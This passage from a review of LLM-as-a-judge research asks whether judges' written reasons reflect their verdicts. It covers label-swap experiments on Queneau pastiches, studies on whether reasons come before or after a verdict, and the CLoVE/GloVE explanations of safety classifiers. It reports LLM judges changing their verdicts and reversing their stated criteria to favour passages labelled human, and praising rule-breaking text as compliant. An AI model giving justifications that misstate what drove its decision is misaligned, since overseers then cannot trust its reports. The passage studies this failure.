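Haverals and Martin coded what the explanations said, so their literary-style study shows more clearly how reasons change. The passages came from *Exercises in Style*, in which Raymond Queneau retells a trivial story about a bus ride in 99 styles, and from language models that rewrote the story in 30 of those styles. Evaluators chose which passage better fitted the style. The author labels were either missing, correct, or swapped between the human and the AI.

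| Evaluators | AI passage chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, passages by GPT-4 | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 LLMs, passages by GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 LLMs, passages by 14 LLMs | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

Both people and LLMs favoured whichever passage was labelled as human-written, and the effect was about two and a half times as large for the LLMs. Haverals and Martin did not ask people for reasons, so the study can't show whether people's explanations change in the same way.

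In each of the 5,846 pairs of explanations, the same LLM discussed the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. The LLM changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's science fiction for invented words such as "astrohelicoptering", but called those words excessive when the passage carried an AI label.

The coders recorded which passage each criterion favoured, so the study can show whether an LLM kept a criterion but said it favoured the other passage. The table covers pairs in which both explanations cited the criterion and made clear which passage it favoured.

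| Criterion | Pairs | Direction reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and sound | 5,056 | 31.4% |
| Formal rules | 1,204 | 30.1% |
| Genre fit | 2,854 | 28.6% |
| Naturalness of voice | 1,364 | 25.4% |
| Novelty | 260 | 13.1% |
| Clarity | 1,057 | 9.0% |

At least one criterion reversed in 96% of pairs where the choice changed, and in about 1% where it stayed the same. This difference is partly to be expected, because an explanation written after a choice has to support that choice. The direction of the reversals is more informative. For every criterion, between 85% and 97% of reversals favoured the passage with the human label.

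Clarity reversed least, but it came up more often when the labels were swapped. Among the pairs where clarity was mentioned, it came up only with swapped labels in 43% and only with correct labels in 15%. Queneau's passages are often hard to follow, so clarity is a convenient reason to prefer the AI passage when it is labelled as human, and an LLM defending Queneau can leave it out.

Judgements about formal rules reversed more than three times as often as judgements about clarity, although anyone can check whether a text follows a formal rule. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contains nine. LLMs chose this attempt 28.9% of the time when the labels were correct and 63.9% of the time when they were swapped. GPT-4o Mini praised it for "effectively omitting the letter". So a reason about content isn't necessarily more trustworthy than one about the surface.

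In most pairs where the choice changed, the label seems to have caused the change. The passages were the same, so the qualities cited in the explanations can't account for the change on their own. They may still have contributed, because believing that a person wrote a passage could make its dialect seem more authentic, and that impression could then decide the choice. Haverals and Martin don't claim that the explanations reveal how the LLMs decided.

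### Reasons before or after the verdict

Only reasons written before a verdict can have influenced it, and in the literary study and the context experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, the judges wrote their reasons afterwards.

Writing reasons first affects the verdicts of some judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether the answer a judge scored higher was also the one it preferred in a direct comparison. Judges were generally less consistent when they decided without first writing an explanation. On the harder questions, consistency fell most for weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B, while a few strong ones, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or improved slightly.

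*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared the verdict implied by the first word or symbol of a judge's output with the verdict the judge reached after writing. Three Qwen3 judges did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When forced to answer such pairs immediately, they mostly chose whichever response came first. Across the 924 pairs where a judge did not open with a verdict, swapping the order of the responses changed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write first. Writing made the judges much less dependent on position, but they were still far from reliable on these pairs. Judges also sometimes opened with one verdict and reached the other after writing, on up to 5.5% of pairs.

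Training a judge to reason can have a similar effect. *JudgeLRM* (2025) describes a judge trained to reason that was less biased towards the first answer than its base model, and more often kept the same verdict when the answers were reordered. If position matters less, something else must matter more, but that need not be the criteria the judge writes down. Writing the extra text may help just by letting the model do more computation.

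The order in which the reasons and the verdict appear can also be misleading. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) compared both orders on a fact-checking task, which is easier than judging two chatbot responses.

| Model | Accuracy, verdict first | Accuracy, reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in all parts of its text over a series of steps rather than writing from left to right. Whether the verdict was placed before or after the justification, LLaDA settled it within the first few steps, long before completing the justification. Reasons placed before the verdict could therefore still be filled in after it. Making the model complete more of its reasoning before settling the verdict eventually lowered accuracy, to 73.8% in the longest test.

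Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their visible answer, so a verdict at the top of that answer may follow pages of reasoning that the reader never sees. The justification below the verdict could fairly summarise that reasoning or be a new defence of the result. To find out whether a judge uses its reasons, a researcher could edit them before it gives a verdict. For example, if a judge has written that only Response B warns about blood pressure, the researcher could change this to Response A and let the judge continue. If such edits never change the verdict, it doesn't depend on the written reasons.

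### Checking reasons against the words that mattered

Gajcin and colleagues explain a judge's harmful-or-harmless labels without relying on the judge's own account. Their method, CLoVE, has a second model propose concepts and keeps only those supported by the words that most affected the judge's decision.

The remaining concepts form an explanation with a "because" and a "despite". If a judge labels "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" as harmful, the explanation might be "because of the request to make a weapon, despite the video game context". The "despite" part shows developers which exception the judge's definition of harm is missing.

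A companion method, GloVE, merges these explanations into general rules. Gajcin and colleagues tested the rules by using them to predict each judge's decisions. Depending on the dataset, the predictions matched 71% to 98% of Granite Guardian's decisions and 57% to 97% of LlamaGuard's.

The highest figures may overstate how well the method works. The rules matched 98% and 97% of decisions on HarmBench, but HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so a rule that called everything harmful could also do well. XSTest is a harder test because it mixes harmful requests with innocent ones that sound harmful. On XSTest, the rules matched 74% of Granite Guardian's decisions and 60% of LlamaGuard's.

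The rules also did little to help people predict the judge's decisions. In a study with 18 participants, those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw rules from an older method. The difference was not significant.

CLoVE checks reasons proposed by another model, so it doesn't show whether a judge's own justifications are accurate. The same check could test whether the words that influenced the verdict support the criteria the judge cited. It would work best for reasons tied to particular words, such as the warning in the coffee response. It would be less suited to length, layout or position, which don't depend on any single word, and it would be hard to apply to complaints that something is missing. The check also relies on a language model to decide whether the words support a concept, and that model could accept weak support. For example, it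 might accept "blood pressure" as support for relevance, completeness or accuracy, even if only one of them had affected the judge's verdict.
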